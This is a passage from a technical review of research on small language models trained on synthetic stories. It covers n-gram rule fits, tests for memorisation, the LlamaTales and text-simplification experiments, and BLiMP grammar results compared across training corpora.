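| Subsets and wildcards | 378 by Nguyen's count | 78.9 | 67.7 |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison because they use the same patterns. Back-off always uses one of the eight unbroken runs (counting the empty run, which predicts the most common token). Choosing among those eight runs after the fact raises the match by 8.5 points on TinyStories and 8.8 on Wikipedia. This increase comes entirely from choosing the rule to fit the model's prediction. The last two rows add both better patterns and more choice, so the figures can't show how much each contributes to the further increases.

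Suppose that, in the prompt about Anne's pockets, the model has written "It's a piece of" and must now name what is in her left pocket. The answer is about forty tokens back, much too far for any rule to use. Some rules probably predict "candy" here and others "cake" or "chocolate". If the model correctly writes "candy", the program selects a rule that predicts "candy" and records a match. If the prompt had put the chocolate in the left pocket and the model had correctly written "chocolate", the program could have selected another rule and recorded a match again. Both outputs would count as matches for the rules, even though only the model kept track of what was in each pocket.

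Nguyen calls the rules descriptive and not explanatory, since they approximate each prediction after the fact without specifying in advance which rule will apply. The choice of rule could carry a lot of information. Specifying one of 378 rules takes up to 8.6 bits, while the model's loss on the stories is about 1.6 bits per token. The choice usually carries much less than 8.6 bits because many rules make the same prediction, but Nguyen didn't measure how much less.

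Nguyen has no control to show how often such a large set of rules matches a prediction just by offering many options. Such a control could apply the same selection to plausible words that no model had predicted, or give the program 378 arbitrary patterns. He does rule out an extreme case, in which every word in the vocabulary has its own rule giving it a probability of 100%. That set would always match the model's top prediction, but the distances would be large whenever the model gave two or more words a substantial probability. With Nguyen's rules, the average distance on TinyStories falls from 0.466 for back-off to 0.274 for the full set. Adding rules can never increase the smallest distance, so the fall is partly guaranteed. The final distance is more informative, because it means that the best rule still puts about 27% of the probability on different tokens from the model, on average.

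In another experiment, Nguyen trained five models on TinyStories with the data in different orders and compared their predictions on about 6,000 seven-token contexts. Where the five models made similar predictions, a single unbroken-run rule usually came close to all of them, even when the full context was rare in the training data. The program had much less choice in this experiment, because it had only eight rules and the chosen one had to fit all five models at once, so the result is better evidence that short patterns describe some predictions. Nguyen found nearly the same behaviour on Wikipedia. He suggests treating the predictions on which the models disagree as noise, but some of them could need more than a short pattern to describe.

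### Stories compared with Wikipedia

The headline figure of 79% for stories comes from a model with 160 million parameters trained for four passes over its data, while the 68% for Wikipedia comes from a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained for one pass. In an appendix, Nguyen removes both differences by training models of three sizes for one pass over each corpus. At 160 million parameters, the best rule matched the model on 79.6% of story tokens and 67.8% of Wikipedia tokens. At 1.4 billion, the figures were 79.3% and 67.7%. The gap of about 12 points therefore comes from the corpora, not from model size or the number of passes.

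These runs include one of the few large models trained only on stories. The larger models predicted the true next token more accurately, rising from 63.2% to 66.9% on the stories and from 50.0% to 54.9% on Wikipedia. The share of predictions that a rule could match hardly changed, so within this range a better model isn't necessarily harder to describe with short patterns.

The gap between the corpora is also about the same whether or not the program can choose a rule (12.8 points with back-off, 11.2 with the full set), so hindsight can't be the main cause. The Wikipedia corpus is much larger, and as Nguyen points out, a larger corpus supplies more n-grams for the rules to use. The gap might therefore be wider with equal amounts of text.

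Short word patterns reproduce a great deal of the predictions of both a story-trained model and a Wikipedia-trained model. The objection is right that they reproduce more of the story-trained model's predictions, so the finding carries over from stories to Wikipedia, but with a smaller magnitude.

Wikipedia, however, is edited prose of one broad type, whereas web pages include advertisements, forum posts, menus and computer code. Boilerplate that appears on thousands of pages would make a web-trained model's output easier to reproduce with short word patterns, but the greater variety of the remaining text would make it harder. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

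### Evidence from later work

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Nguyen's fit on a web-trained model. The nearest evidence is correlational. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites eleven studies, including Nguyen's, to support the claim that neural language models' probabilities correlate highly with n-gram probabilities, especially early in training. This suggests that reliance on short patterns isn't limited to models trained on children's stories. But a correlation only means that words with higher n-gram probabilities tend to get higher probabilities from the model. It doesn't measure the share of predictions that n-grams can reproduce, so there is no web figure to compare with 79% and 68%.

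Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, tested the second step more directly by measuring how well different methods predict the text itself. They compared losses on TinyStories, limiting every method to the same number of preceding tokens. They tested tables of n-gram counts, a method that looks up the longest match in the training text, several transformers, and their own tree-grams, which are small networks that combine neighbouring tokens step by step in a tree. Up to a context of about eight tokens, tree-grams did about as well as the transformers, and both did far better than the methods based on counting.

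A model may need only a few tokens of context for most of its predictions and still do better than a table of those same tokens. In a table, "the grumpy nurse" and "the kind nurse" are unrelated entries, but a neural network can represent "grumpy" and "kind" similarly and apply what it has learned about one phrase to the other. Nguyen's wildcards capture a crude version of this, which may be one reason they improve the match.

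Deep transformers also did better than tree-grams with longer contexts, up to about 32 tokens. Das and colleagues found that text generated by tree-grams held together only at the level of words when the model worked with three-token sequences, and at the level of sentences with 32. Their judgement was informal, but it suggests that very short patterns can't account for the fluency of whole stories, even if they account for most individual tokens. The researchers also trained tree-grams on Wikipedia articles and web pages. But a tree-gram learns from the text, not from another model's predictions, so its loss doesn't show how many of an existing model's predictions a simple rule can match.

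Nguyen thinks the best current language models go well beyond n-gram rules, and gives the example of writing a rhyming thirty-line poem about mathematics. He speculates that a similar analysis might still work if the rules used categories of words instead of individual tokens, but nobody has yet worked out what those rules would be.

### Do the models copy their stories?

A model that repeats its training stories would also look fluent, so the objection has a more extreme form in which story-trained models mostly copy. It helps to distinguish three things that a model might do:

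- *Copying* reproduces a long passage from a training story, perhaps with the names changed.
- *Recombining* joins short familiar phrases into a passage that no training story contains.
- *Generalising* gives a suitable continuation in a situation where familiar phrases don't determine the answer.

Eldan and Li tested for copying by giving models roughly the first 40% of each of 100 training stories to complete. They then measured what fraction of the two-word sequences in each completion also appeared in the original ending. For example, if the completion were "she ran to the park" and the original ending were "they ran to the house", the score would be 0.5, because two of the completion's four two-word sequences ("ran to" and "to the") appear in the original. Most completions differed greatly from the original endings. The test was fairly demanding because the models had seen those endings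 during training.

Eldan and Li also searched the whole corpus for the story most similar to each completion. In the example they print, that story shares only 29% of the completion's two-word sequences, but its plot is close to the prompt's. In the prompt, Tim annoys Jen by pointing a noisy laser at her doll, and she tells him to stop. In the most similar story, Tom annoys Lila with a noisy horn while she plays with her doll, and she tells him to stop. The example shows that phrase overlap can miss a repeated plot, which is why Eldan and Li could not rule out complex template matching. It doesn't show that the model copied a plot, because the prompt was itself the beginning of a training story, so the resemblance is between two stories in the corpus.

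Eldan and Li report that most of the four- and five-word sequences in their models' stories never occur in the training data, but this looks doubtful. The version of TinyStories that Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick used has 920 million tokens and only 87.5 million distinct four-token sequences, so the average sequence occurs more than ten times. The standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sequence is new is the number of sequences seen exactly once divided by the total number of sequences. At most 87.5 million sequences can have been seen exactly once, so the estimate is at most 87.5/920, or 9.5%. The true figure for a new story is probably somewhat higher, because unusual names and words cluster within stories and Eldan and Li's corpus was smaller. But it seems unlikely to exceed half unless the models wrote much stranger phrases than the training stories contain.

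Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured novelty again in 2025, as the percentage of n-grams in a model's output that don't appear in its training text. They found substantial novelty in models trained on synthetic stories, particularly for n-grams of three to five tokens, and concluded that the models recombine patterns and don't merely memorise text. This is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying.

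Novelty alone is a weak measure of quality or generalisation, since a string of random words would be almost entirely new. It also depends on the training text. Models trained on TinyStories produced the fewest new n-grams, followed by those trained on LlamaTales-Jr and LlamaTales-GRE, while models trained on FineWeb produced far more. The four corpora rank in the same order by number of distinct n-grams. A small web-trained model may therefore produce more new phrases simply because it imitates more varied text, and some of those phrases may be mistakes.

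Evidence that a model generalises has to come from text it couldn't produce by repeating familiar phrases. Eldan and Li checked that the prompt about Tom's soup shares no six-word sequence with the corpus, and their story-trained model still continued it sensibly. They also made a version of TinyStories in which instructions came before each story. Some instructions listed words to include and others summarised the plot, but no training example had both. When given both kinds at once, a model with 33 million parameters still wrote a story about a bus that envies a shiny new car. The story used all three required words and followed most of the summary, but left out the operation that was supposed to make the bus faster.

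This is only one printed example, but copying a story or looking up a seven-token pattern would be unlikely to produce it, because the model had to combine two kinds of instruction that it had only seen separately. It did so within the kind of story it was trained on, which is much easier than working with unfamiliar text. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that small models trained on synthetic stories became much less coherent on unfamiliar text.

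## Experiments that vary the training text

The stories are easy to read, repetitive, short and machine-written, so measuring them can't show which of these properties lets small models write them fluently. Training the same models on different texts can separate some of the properties. When Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick made the language of the stories much harder, the models' output stayed just as coherent, so childlike language doesn't explain their fluency. Repetition is a likelier cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

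### The LlamaTales experiment

The main comparison is between LlamaTales-Jr and LlamaTales-GRE, which Llama 3.1 8B wrote from two versions of the TinyStories prompt. The Jr prompt specifies words that a five-year-old would understand. The GRE prompt describes an author whose readers have a college graduate's vocabulary, and its word list is much harder. In a conference talk, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave "verisimilitude", "itinerant" and "ephemeral" as examples.

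The two corpora differ in more than vocabulary, because the GRE prompt also mentions intricate plots and emotional depth, and the GRE stories are almost twice as long. The GRE stories still have stock openings, and two of the three printed in the paper begin with "In the mystical realm of".

| | TinyStories | LlamaTales-Jr | LlamaTales-GRE | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School grade level (Flesch–Kincaid) | 2.4 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
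| Readability score, 1–100 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 64.8 | 68.2 |
| Coherence score, 1–100 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 77.4 |
| Tokens per document | 187 | 283 | 501 | 497 |

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct assigned the readability and coherence scores. (An appendix gives the readability of LlamaTales-GRE as 72.7 instead of 64.8, but both figures are far below the scores of the children's corpora.)

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained transformers of six sizes on each of the four corpora. The smallest had one layer and 262,000 parameters, and the largest had eight layers and 33 million, not counting embeddings. Each model processed 10 billion tokens in total, over ten passes through its corpus. It then continued 1,000 excerpts of 50 tokens from held-out documents, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct graded the coherence of the results from 1 to 100. Under the grading instructions, coherent text had to build from sentence to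 sentence and not be a heap of related information.

A grader from the Llama family might give higher scores to text written by another Llama model. This probably had little effect, since TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, scored about the same as LlamaTales-Jr. The grader might also rate text as more coherent because it is easy to read. The researchers checked this on passages that teachers had rated for difficulty, and the coherence scores had almost no correlation with those ratings (0.03).

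The 33-million-parameter model trained on LlamaTales-GRE was about as coherent on excerpts from that corpus as Llama-3.1-70B, a web-trained model with 2,000 times as many parameters. Models trained on LlamaTales-Jr did about equally well on excerpts from their own corpus. The same pattern held for synthetic sports articles, news and history, but small models trained on FineWeb struggled even with FineWeb excerpts.

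This is good evidence that small models can become fluent without simple vocabulary or childish subjects. It is much weaker evidence of how a small model compares with Llama-3.1-70B in general, because the small model was trained on two million stories of exactly the kind it had to continue.

### Learning speed and the learnability ratio

The hard vocabulary didn't slow learning either. After one epoch, the model trained on LlamaTales-GRE scored above 85 for coherence. The models trained on TinyStories and LlamaTales-Jr started lower and needed more epochs to catch up. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick argue that this contradicts the comparison with child development, according to which simpler language should make learning faster.

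The corpora themselves are not equally coherent, so the researchers also defined a *learnability ratio*:

learnability ratio = coherence of the model's output / coherence of its training text.

A ratio of 1 means the model's output is as coherent as its training text. After one epoch, the GRE model's ratio is at least 85 / 94.4 = 0.90.

A model trained on LlamaTales-Jr would need a score of 80.6 for the same ratio, and one trained on TinyStories would need 81.1. Either model could score four points below the GRE model and still be as close, proportionally, to the coherence score of its own training text. The comparison over epochs uses raw scores, so part of the GRE model's early lead may reflect better-written training text. The GRE stories were also longer, which may have helped because a longer story gives more practice at continuing a plot. The results therefore show that hard vocabulary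 didn't delay coherence, but not that it caused the faster start.

At the end of training, the ratio was close to 1 for the synthetic corpora and significantly lower for the web corpora. By arithmetic alone, the low coherence of web pages would raise the ratio rather than lower it, because the model's output score is divided by the score of its training text. For example, a model with an output score of 60 would have a ratio of 0.64 if trained on LlamaTales-GRE, but 0.78 if trained on FineWeb.

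### Prompts from other corpora

The small models' coherence scores fell sharply when Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave them excerpts from any corpus other than their training corpus. Models trained on LlamaTales-GRE did badly even on LlamaTales-Jr, although the same generator produced both.

The main exception was that models trained on TinyStories and models trained on LlamaTales-Jr kept some of their coherence on excerpts from the other corpus. The two corpora differ mainly in the language model that generated them, so the trained models had learned something about a kind of story, not only one generator's habits.

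In one of the printed examples, Lily, who loves rice, is playing with Tom in the park when they see a box with a sign that says "Prize inside". The 33-million-parameter models continued as follows:

- *TinyStories:* A monster jumps out of the box and takes the children to its lair, and they never eat rice again.
- *LlamaTales-Jr:* Lily and Tom find a chocolate bar and learn that sharing is caring, although Tom is somehow both beside Lily and playing nearby.
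- *LlamaTales-GRE:* Lily neglects her "Instagram blog" and later goes "out as a bird".
- *FineWeb:* Lily "must catch her own throat", and her other friend has to pay someone a lot of money.

The FineWeb model's failure suggests that training on varied web pages doesn't make such a small model robust. Even Pythia-12B, a web-trained model more than 300 times larger, wrote that Lily "counted her eyes and picked one". One prompt isn't enough to rank the models, but the results suggest that story-trained models aren't the only ones that do poorly on unfamiliar text.

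Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick suggest that the models are brittle because their training text is statistically simple. The cause could also be the models' small size or the single kind of document in each synthetic corpus. The two researchers note that training on a mixture of synthetic corpora might help, but they didn't try it. For now, researchers who give a story-trained model a newspaper article will mostly observe its failures on an unfamiliar kind of text.

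### Is low diversity the cause?

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick conclude that statistical simplicity predicts learnability better than readability does. They plotted the learnability ratio against the number of distinct three-token sequences in each corpus, and the ratio was lower for the more diverse corpora.

The weakness of this evidence is that the ratios only separate synthetic corpora from web corpora, as the n-gram counts do. Every low-diversity corpus is also machine-written, follows a single format and is unusually clean. The synthetic corpora have coherence scores of 89.5 to 94.5, compared with 60.2 to 77.6 for FineWeb, Dolma and SlimPajama. Plotting the ratio against coherence would therefore show the same two clusters, and one could just as easily conclude that small models learn well from clean text.

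Comparing only the synthetic corpora removes some of these differences, and the results don't favour diversity as an explanation of learning speed. LlamaTales-GRE has more distinct n-grams than TinyStories or LlamaTales-Jr, yet the model trained on it became coherent soonest. In their talk, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick more cautiously presented n-gram diversity as a hypothesis and the result as a correlation.

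#### Artificial grammars

Statistical simplicity can be easier to isolate in artificial text. In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) generated sequences of numbered tokens from random grammars. Each grammar had a set number of word classes and tokens, and rules for combining them. More complicated grammars produced sequences that were harder for gzip to compress. The compressed size was 11% of the original for the simplest of the six datasets and 61% for the most complicated.

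Pandey trained models with 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 100 million tokens from each dataset. At every model size, training converged faster on the more compressible data. This could have been an effect of vocabulary size, which grew from 20 tokens to 2,000, so Pandey also built grammars with exactly 300 tokens each. Compressibility still predicted how the loss depended on model size and the amount of data. When Pandey instead varied the grammars while keeping compressibility roughly constant, that dependence didn't change significantly.

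None of these sequences is cleaner or easier to read than the others, so the experiment shows that statistical simplicity can affect learning by itself. However, Pandey measured loss, and the sequences have no meaning for a grader to judge. The fitted equations are also unreliable. They include a term for the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. That loss can't be negative, but its fitted value is negative for four of the five datasets listed, and is −1,693 for one of them. The general direction of the results is therefore more trustworthy than the fitted values.

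#### A prediction for natural text

Cagnetta and colleagues found a more precise connection between the statistics of a text and how fast models learn it, and they tested it on both TinyStories and WikiText. Their argument starts from the fact that a model can use an earlier token only if the training text contains enough evidence that it matters. Suppose the correlation between tokens n positions apart declines as n^−β. In a corpus of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^−1/2. The correlation stands out from the noise only up to a distance n*, where

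n*^−β ≈ P^−1/2, so n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

More text therefore lets the model use tokens from further back. As described earlier, the entropy that longer context could still remove declines as n^−γ. Substituting n* for n gives the predicted loss:

loss − H∞ ∝ P^−γ/(2β),

where H∞ is the entropy with unlimited context. The measured values of γ and β give an exponent of 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) = 0.18 for TinyStories and 0.265 / (2 × 0.94) = 0.14 for WikiText. Doubling the amount of text should thus remove about 12% of the remaining excess loss on TinyStories and 9% on WikiText. The losses of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers closely followed these predictions.

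The pattern therefore carries over from stories to encyclopaedia articles, but its size has to be recalculated from the new text. The prediction assumes that models quickly learn to use the context within reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks and n-gram models. It is also about loss, whereas Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's argument is about the coherence of generated text. Together with the artificial grammars, the prediction makes the general claim about statistical simplicity more plausible, but it does not show that n-gram diversity explains the LlamaTales results.

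### Keeping only web text with simple words

Another approach is to filter web text for simple passages. For *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* (2024), Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues took a vocabulary of 21,036 words from transcripts of speech to children. They then searched SlimPajama for passages in which no more than 1.5% of the words fell outside that vocabulary. This gave them simple text written by people instead of generated by a model.

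They trained models on this filtered text and on ordinary SlimPajama text, with about 2.1 billion tokens in each case. Here are the losses of the eight-layer models on held-out text from their own corpus, converted from perplexity to nats:

| Parameters | Filtered text | Ordinary text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 4.38 | 5.10 | 0.73 |
| 5.9 million | 3.72 | 4.25 | 0.53 |
| 16 million | 3.49 | 3.90 | 0.41 |
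| 49 million | 3.28 | 3.57 | 0.29 |
| 165 million | 3.02 | 3.37 | 0.34 |

Simplifying the training text helped the smallest model about twice as much as the largest. This fits Eldan and Li's hypothesis that broad text is a particular problem for small models, so the effect of a change in text measured at 1 million parameters would be a poor estimate of the effect at 165 million.

The filter also changed the mix of sources. Books made up 4% of the ordinary training text and 51% of the filtered text, presumably because novels contain more long passages in everyday words than web pages do. The largest model trained on ordinary text had a higher loss on the filtered text (3.52 nats) than on ordinary text (3.37), so the filtered text wasn't easier for every model. Some of the advantage in the table therefore comes from testing models on the same kind of text they were trained on.

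Muckatira and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to grade continuations of 50 short prompts, half of them from TinyStories. Their model, which had 165 million parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of filtered text, was more coherent than Pythia-160M and about equal to Pythia-410M in grammar and creativity. This is a much smaller gain than in the LlamaTales experiment, where a model with 33 million parameters was as coherent as one with 70 billion. The difference suggests that a simple vocabulary contributes only a little to the fluency of story-trained models, although Muckatira and colleagues' test was harder because its prompts didn't come from their model's training corpus.

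#### Tasks in the prompt

The study mainly tested whether training on simpler text would let small models perform tasks from a prompt, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning and had mostly seen it in models with billions of parameters. Across eight tasks restricted to the simple vocabulary, the 165-million-parameter model averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 62% for Pythia-1B. On the unrestricted versions, it averaged 56% and Pythia-1B averaged 61%.

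The smaller model's lead over Pythia-1B depends on a single task, RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The smaller model scored 79% on RTE, while Pythia-1B scored 50%, no better than chance. On the other seven tasks, the smaller model averaged about 62% and Pythia-1B about 63%. This is still a respectable result for a model one-sixth the size, but it doesn't show that the smaller model was better overall.

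Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help. On seven of the tasks, the average accuracy of the 165-million-parameter model fell from 62% with no examples to 54% with four. Muckatira and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in the prompt probably requires larger models even when the language is simple.

Comparing models of equal size trained on equal amounts of text shows the effect of filtering more clearly. Which corpus was better depended on the test and even on the wording of its questions. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the largest model trained on filtered text scored 64% and its counterpart trained on ordinary text scored 60%, with no restriction on the test vocabulary. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, the filtered-text model scored 33% and the ordinary-text model scored 37%. On the ARC-Easy questions that used only simple words, the filtered-text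 model scored 40% and the ordinary-text model scored 37%.

### Rewriting web pages in simpler language

Rewriting a corpus, unlike filtering it, can keep the subject matter roughly the same. In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to simplify 2 billion tokens of educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, one paragraph at a time. They dropped paragraphs without a usable simplified version, so every paragraph in the original corpus had a counterpart in the simplified one.

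The simplified corpus had 1.71 billion tokens and 2.8 million different words, down from 5.2 million in the original. Most paragraphs shared few two-word sequences with the originals, but 79% of paragraphs scored above 0.8 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical. Some content was lost. In one example, the writer of the original is sitting in an office and regrets not telling someone how inappropriate his comments were. The simplified version omits the office and changes "his comments" to comments by "someone".

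Velasco and Roque trained models with 28 million to 500 million parameters on each corpus for one epoch. The smaller models predicted their text less well than the 500-million-parameter model did, but the gap was narrower on the simplified text. Simplification narrowed the gap most at 28 million parameters, which agrees with Muckatira and colleagues' finding that it matters most for the smallest models.

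However, Velasco and Roque compared absolute differences in perplexity, which favours easier text. If perplexity rose from 20 to 30 on the originals and from 12 to 18 on the simplified text, the increases would be 10 and 6, even though perplexity grew by half and loss rose by 0.41 nats in both cases. The losses from the filtering experiment don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the effect of text depends on model size.

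Simplifying the training text hardly changed performance on language-understanding tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model (trained it further on labelled examples) for seven tasks, such as deciding whether two questions have the same meaning. At 28 million parameters, the average score was 67.4 after training on the original text and 67.1 after training on the simplified text. At 500 million, the scores were 71.2 and 70.8. The largest difference at any size was 0.8 points, in favour of the simplified text. Models with no earlier training on either corpus scored 61 to 63, so training on either one helped.

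Without fine-tuning, the differences were larger. Models trained on the original text scored higher on ARC-Easy at five of the six model sizes, by as much as 7 points at 500 million parameters, while accuracy on grammar tests was similar. The rewritten paragraphs left out details, which may explain part of the gap on ARC-Easy's science questions, so the gap isn't necessarily an effect of simpler language. The 500-million-parameter models did worse than the 256-million-parameter ones on several tests, which Velasco and Roque attribute to the small amount of training text.

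This experiment comes closest to separating machine authorship from narrow subject matter. The simplified paragraphs are machine-written, like the LlamaTales stories, but cover the same subjects as the web pages. If small models trained on them could write coherent text, clean prose would be a better explanation than low diversity. If they struggled as the FineWeb models did, breadth would be the more likely problem. Velasco and Roque didn't have any of their models' writing graded, so the question remains open.

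### Broader and mixed synthetic corpora

Another test would be to make the synthetic stories more varied, but using more models to generate them may not be enough. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current language models and found that 88.3% of them contained at least one of 11 words. These words include the names Elias and Mara, as well as settings and professions such as "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". The four models differed little.

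The stories came from only five prompts, so some repetition was inevitable. Adding random words and themes to the prompts, like those used for TinyStories and SimpleStories, would reduce it. But the prompts don't explain why different models used the same unusual words. These words are uncommon in published literature and in the web-scale text that models first learn from. Hamilton and Mimno found them in preference data, which developers use later in training to make models write what people prefer, and they think all four models probably learned from the same data. If so, a corpus written by four such models could be much less varied than readers would expect from four generators.

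Recent studies have also extended or mixed the story corpora, though mostly for other purposes. *Multilingual TinyStories* reports that models trained on synthetic stories were better at continuing stories and keeping characters consistent than models trained on web text. The paper calls these experiments preliminary, and the tasks are close to what the story-trained models were trained on. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) combined 39.7 million words of TinyStories with books, simple Wikipedia articles and film subtitles to form the training text for a study of how to generate additional data.

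*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) studies grammar with a more controlled mixture. The researchers trained GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, then replaced 1% of that text with synthetic documents in many genres and kept every other training setting the same. A similar experiment could add increasing amounts of web text to TinyStories and grade the models' coherence on story and web prompts. No study from 2026 seems to have done this, so nobody yet knows how much variety a small model can learn from before its stories stop making sense.

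## Tests of grammar and comprehension outside the stories

Eldan and Li concluded that their models wrote stories with "almost perfect grammar". The objection's third step is that such fluency doesn't show competence in language, and that testing this competence requires sentences unlike those in the stories. Theodoropoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024) found in *BERTtime Stories* that TinyStories-33M scored 64.8% on BLiMP, a widely used grammar test where guessing scores 50%. Web-trained GPT-2 models score about 84%. The objection is therefore right that fluent stories are a poor guide to general grammar. But these scores are averages, and story-trained models do well on some kinds of sentence and worse than chance on others.

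### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model gets the pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For example, if a model gives "annoy" a probability of 0.0004 after "The cats" and "annoys" 0.0001, and assigns the rest of each sentence the same probability, the first sentence is four times as probable as the second. The model gets this pair right even though it gave both verbs a low probability.

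A model choosing at random would score about 50%. A score well below 50% means the model systematically chooses the ungrammatical sentence.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues) contains 67 tests of 1,000 sentence pairs each, covering 12 grammatical phenomena. A program generated the sentences by filling in templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Some sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally odd. Individual people chose the sentence intended as grammatical 88.6% of the time.

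### Stories against a more varied corpus

Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison in *Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models*. They trained transformers with 17, 58 and 91 million parameters on TinyStories and on BabyLM. For each combination of model size and dataset, they trained new models on increasing amounts of text, from 2 million to 160 million tokens and then the full corpus, with three repetitions, for a total of 180 models.

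Unlike web text, BabyLM is about 56% transcribed speech, and about 40% of it is addressed to children or suitable for them, according to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025).

The table shows the results of the 91-million-parameter models after training on 160 million tokens, averaged over the tests for each phenomenon. The last two columns are Warstadt and colleagues' scores for a 5-gram model, based on counts from 3.1 billion tokens of news, and for GPT-2 large.

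| Phenomenon | Example (correct / incorrect) | Stories | BabyLM | 5-gram | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 93 | 89 | 80 | 92 |
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 82 | 96 | 48 | 99 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 73 | 92 | 70 | 96 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 69 | 72 | 64 | 81 |
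| Filler–gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 67 | 74 | 60 | 81 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 67 | 68 | 54 | 79 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 66 | 78 | 72 | 82 |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 62 | 72 | 69 | 82 |
| Ellipsis | … and Stacey cleans a few / a few important | 61 | 79 | 37 | 89 |
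| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 55 | 77 | 60 | 86 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing / Which is John fixing bikes | 48 | 59 | 57 | 73 |
| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 43 | 53 | 46 | 77 |
| **All 67 tests** | | **62** | **73** | **61** | **83** |

The story-trained model and the 5-gram model have almost the same overall score, but they succeed on different phenomena, so the totals alone don't show that the story-trained model works like a table of counts, as the objection claims.

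The largest gap between the two corpora, 22 points, is in subject–verb agreement. A likely reason is that the stories are mostly in the past tense, where English verbs other than "was" and "were" have the same form for singular and plural subjects. Training mainly on sentences like "the cats annoyed Tim" gives a model few examples of when to use "annoy" and when to use "annoys".

#### Model size and amount of text

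Model size made little difference to scores. Between 17 and 91 million parameters, the average rose from 61% to 62% for models trained on stories and from 71% to 73% for those trained on BabyLM. Paraskeva and colleagues write that the largest model was consistently better than the middle one, but at 160 million tokens the middle one was level with it on BabyLM and a point ahead on stories. Warstadt and colleagues also found little effect of size in web-trained models. Four versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, all scored within about a point of 84%. At these sizes, the training text affects scores far more than the number of parameters does.

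More stories don't close the gap either. Paraskeva and colleagues' story-trained models stopped improving on BLiMP at around 64 million tokens. Theodoropoulos and colleagues saw a similar limit when they trained one of Eldan and Li's architectures on different amounts of TinyStories:

| Words of stories | BLiMP | Grammar of generated stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 55.5 | 4.56 |
| 25 million | 59.9 | 6.00 |
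| 50 million | 62.8 | 6.01 |
| 100 million | 64.8 | 6.17 |
| 440 million | 64.6 | 5.88 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the stories. Its grades barely rose after 25 million words, but BLiMP scores gained another five points before levelling off.

None of these studies trained a web model of the same size on the same number of tokens, so GPT-2's lead of about 20 points partly reflects its larger training set, which Warstadt and colleagues estimate at 8 billion tokens. They also tested two networks trained on 83 million and 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, and both scored just under 70%. These networks allow a fairer comparison by amount of text, though their architectures were different. Their scores fall between those of the models trained on TinyStories and BabyLM.

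### Does the ranking hold in other experiments?

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. In 2024 its organisers began to let participants choose their own text, and two entries compared TinyStories with the standard corpus. Here are the BLiMP scores from all three studies:

| Study and model | Training text | Stories | BabyLM |
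|---|---|---|---|
| Yam and Paek, GPT-2, 18M parameters | 10M words | 57.5 | 63.7 |
| Yam and Paek, GPT-2, 44M | 10M words | 57.1 | 65.6 |
| Yam and Paek, GPT-2, 97M | 10M words | 59.1 | 66.0 |
| Yam and Paek, Llama, 20M | 10M words | 51.1 | 62.8 |
| Theodoropoulos and colleagues, LTG-BERT | 10M words | 59.8 | 62.8 |
| Theodoropoulos and colleagues, LTG-BERT | 100M words | 61.2 | 64.0 |
| Paraskeva and colleagues, Llama, 17M | 160M tokens | 61 | 71 |
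| Paraskeva and colleagues, Llama, 58M | 160M tokens | 63 | 73 |
| Paraskeva and colleagues, Llama, 91M | 160M tokens | 62 | 73 |

BabyLM does better at every size and with every architecture tested, by 3 to 12 points. The gap is smallest for LTG-BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues replaced only half of BabyLM with stories, for a total of 100 million words. A model trained on this mixture scored 65.5% on this test, slightly above one trained on BabyLM alone. Stories may therefore be adequate training text for grammar as long as something else supplies the constructions they lack.

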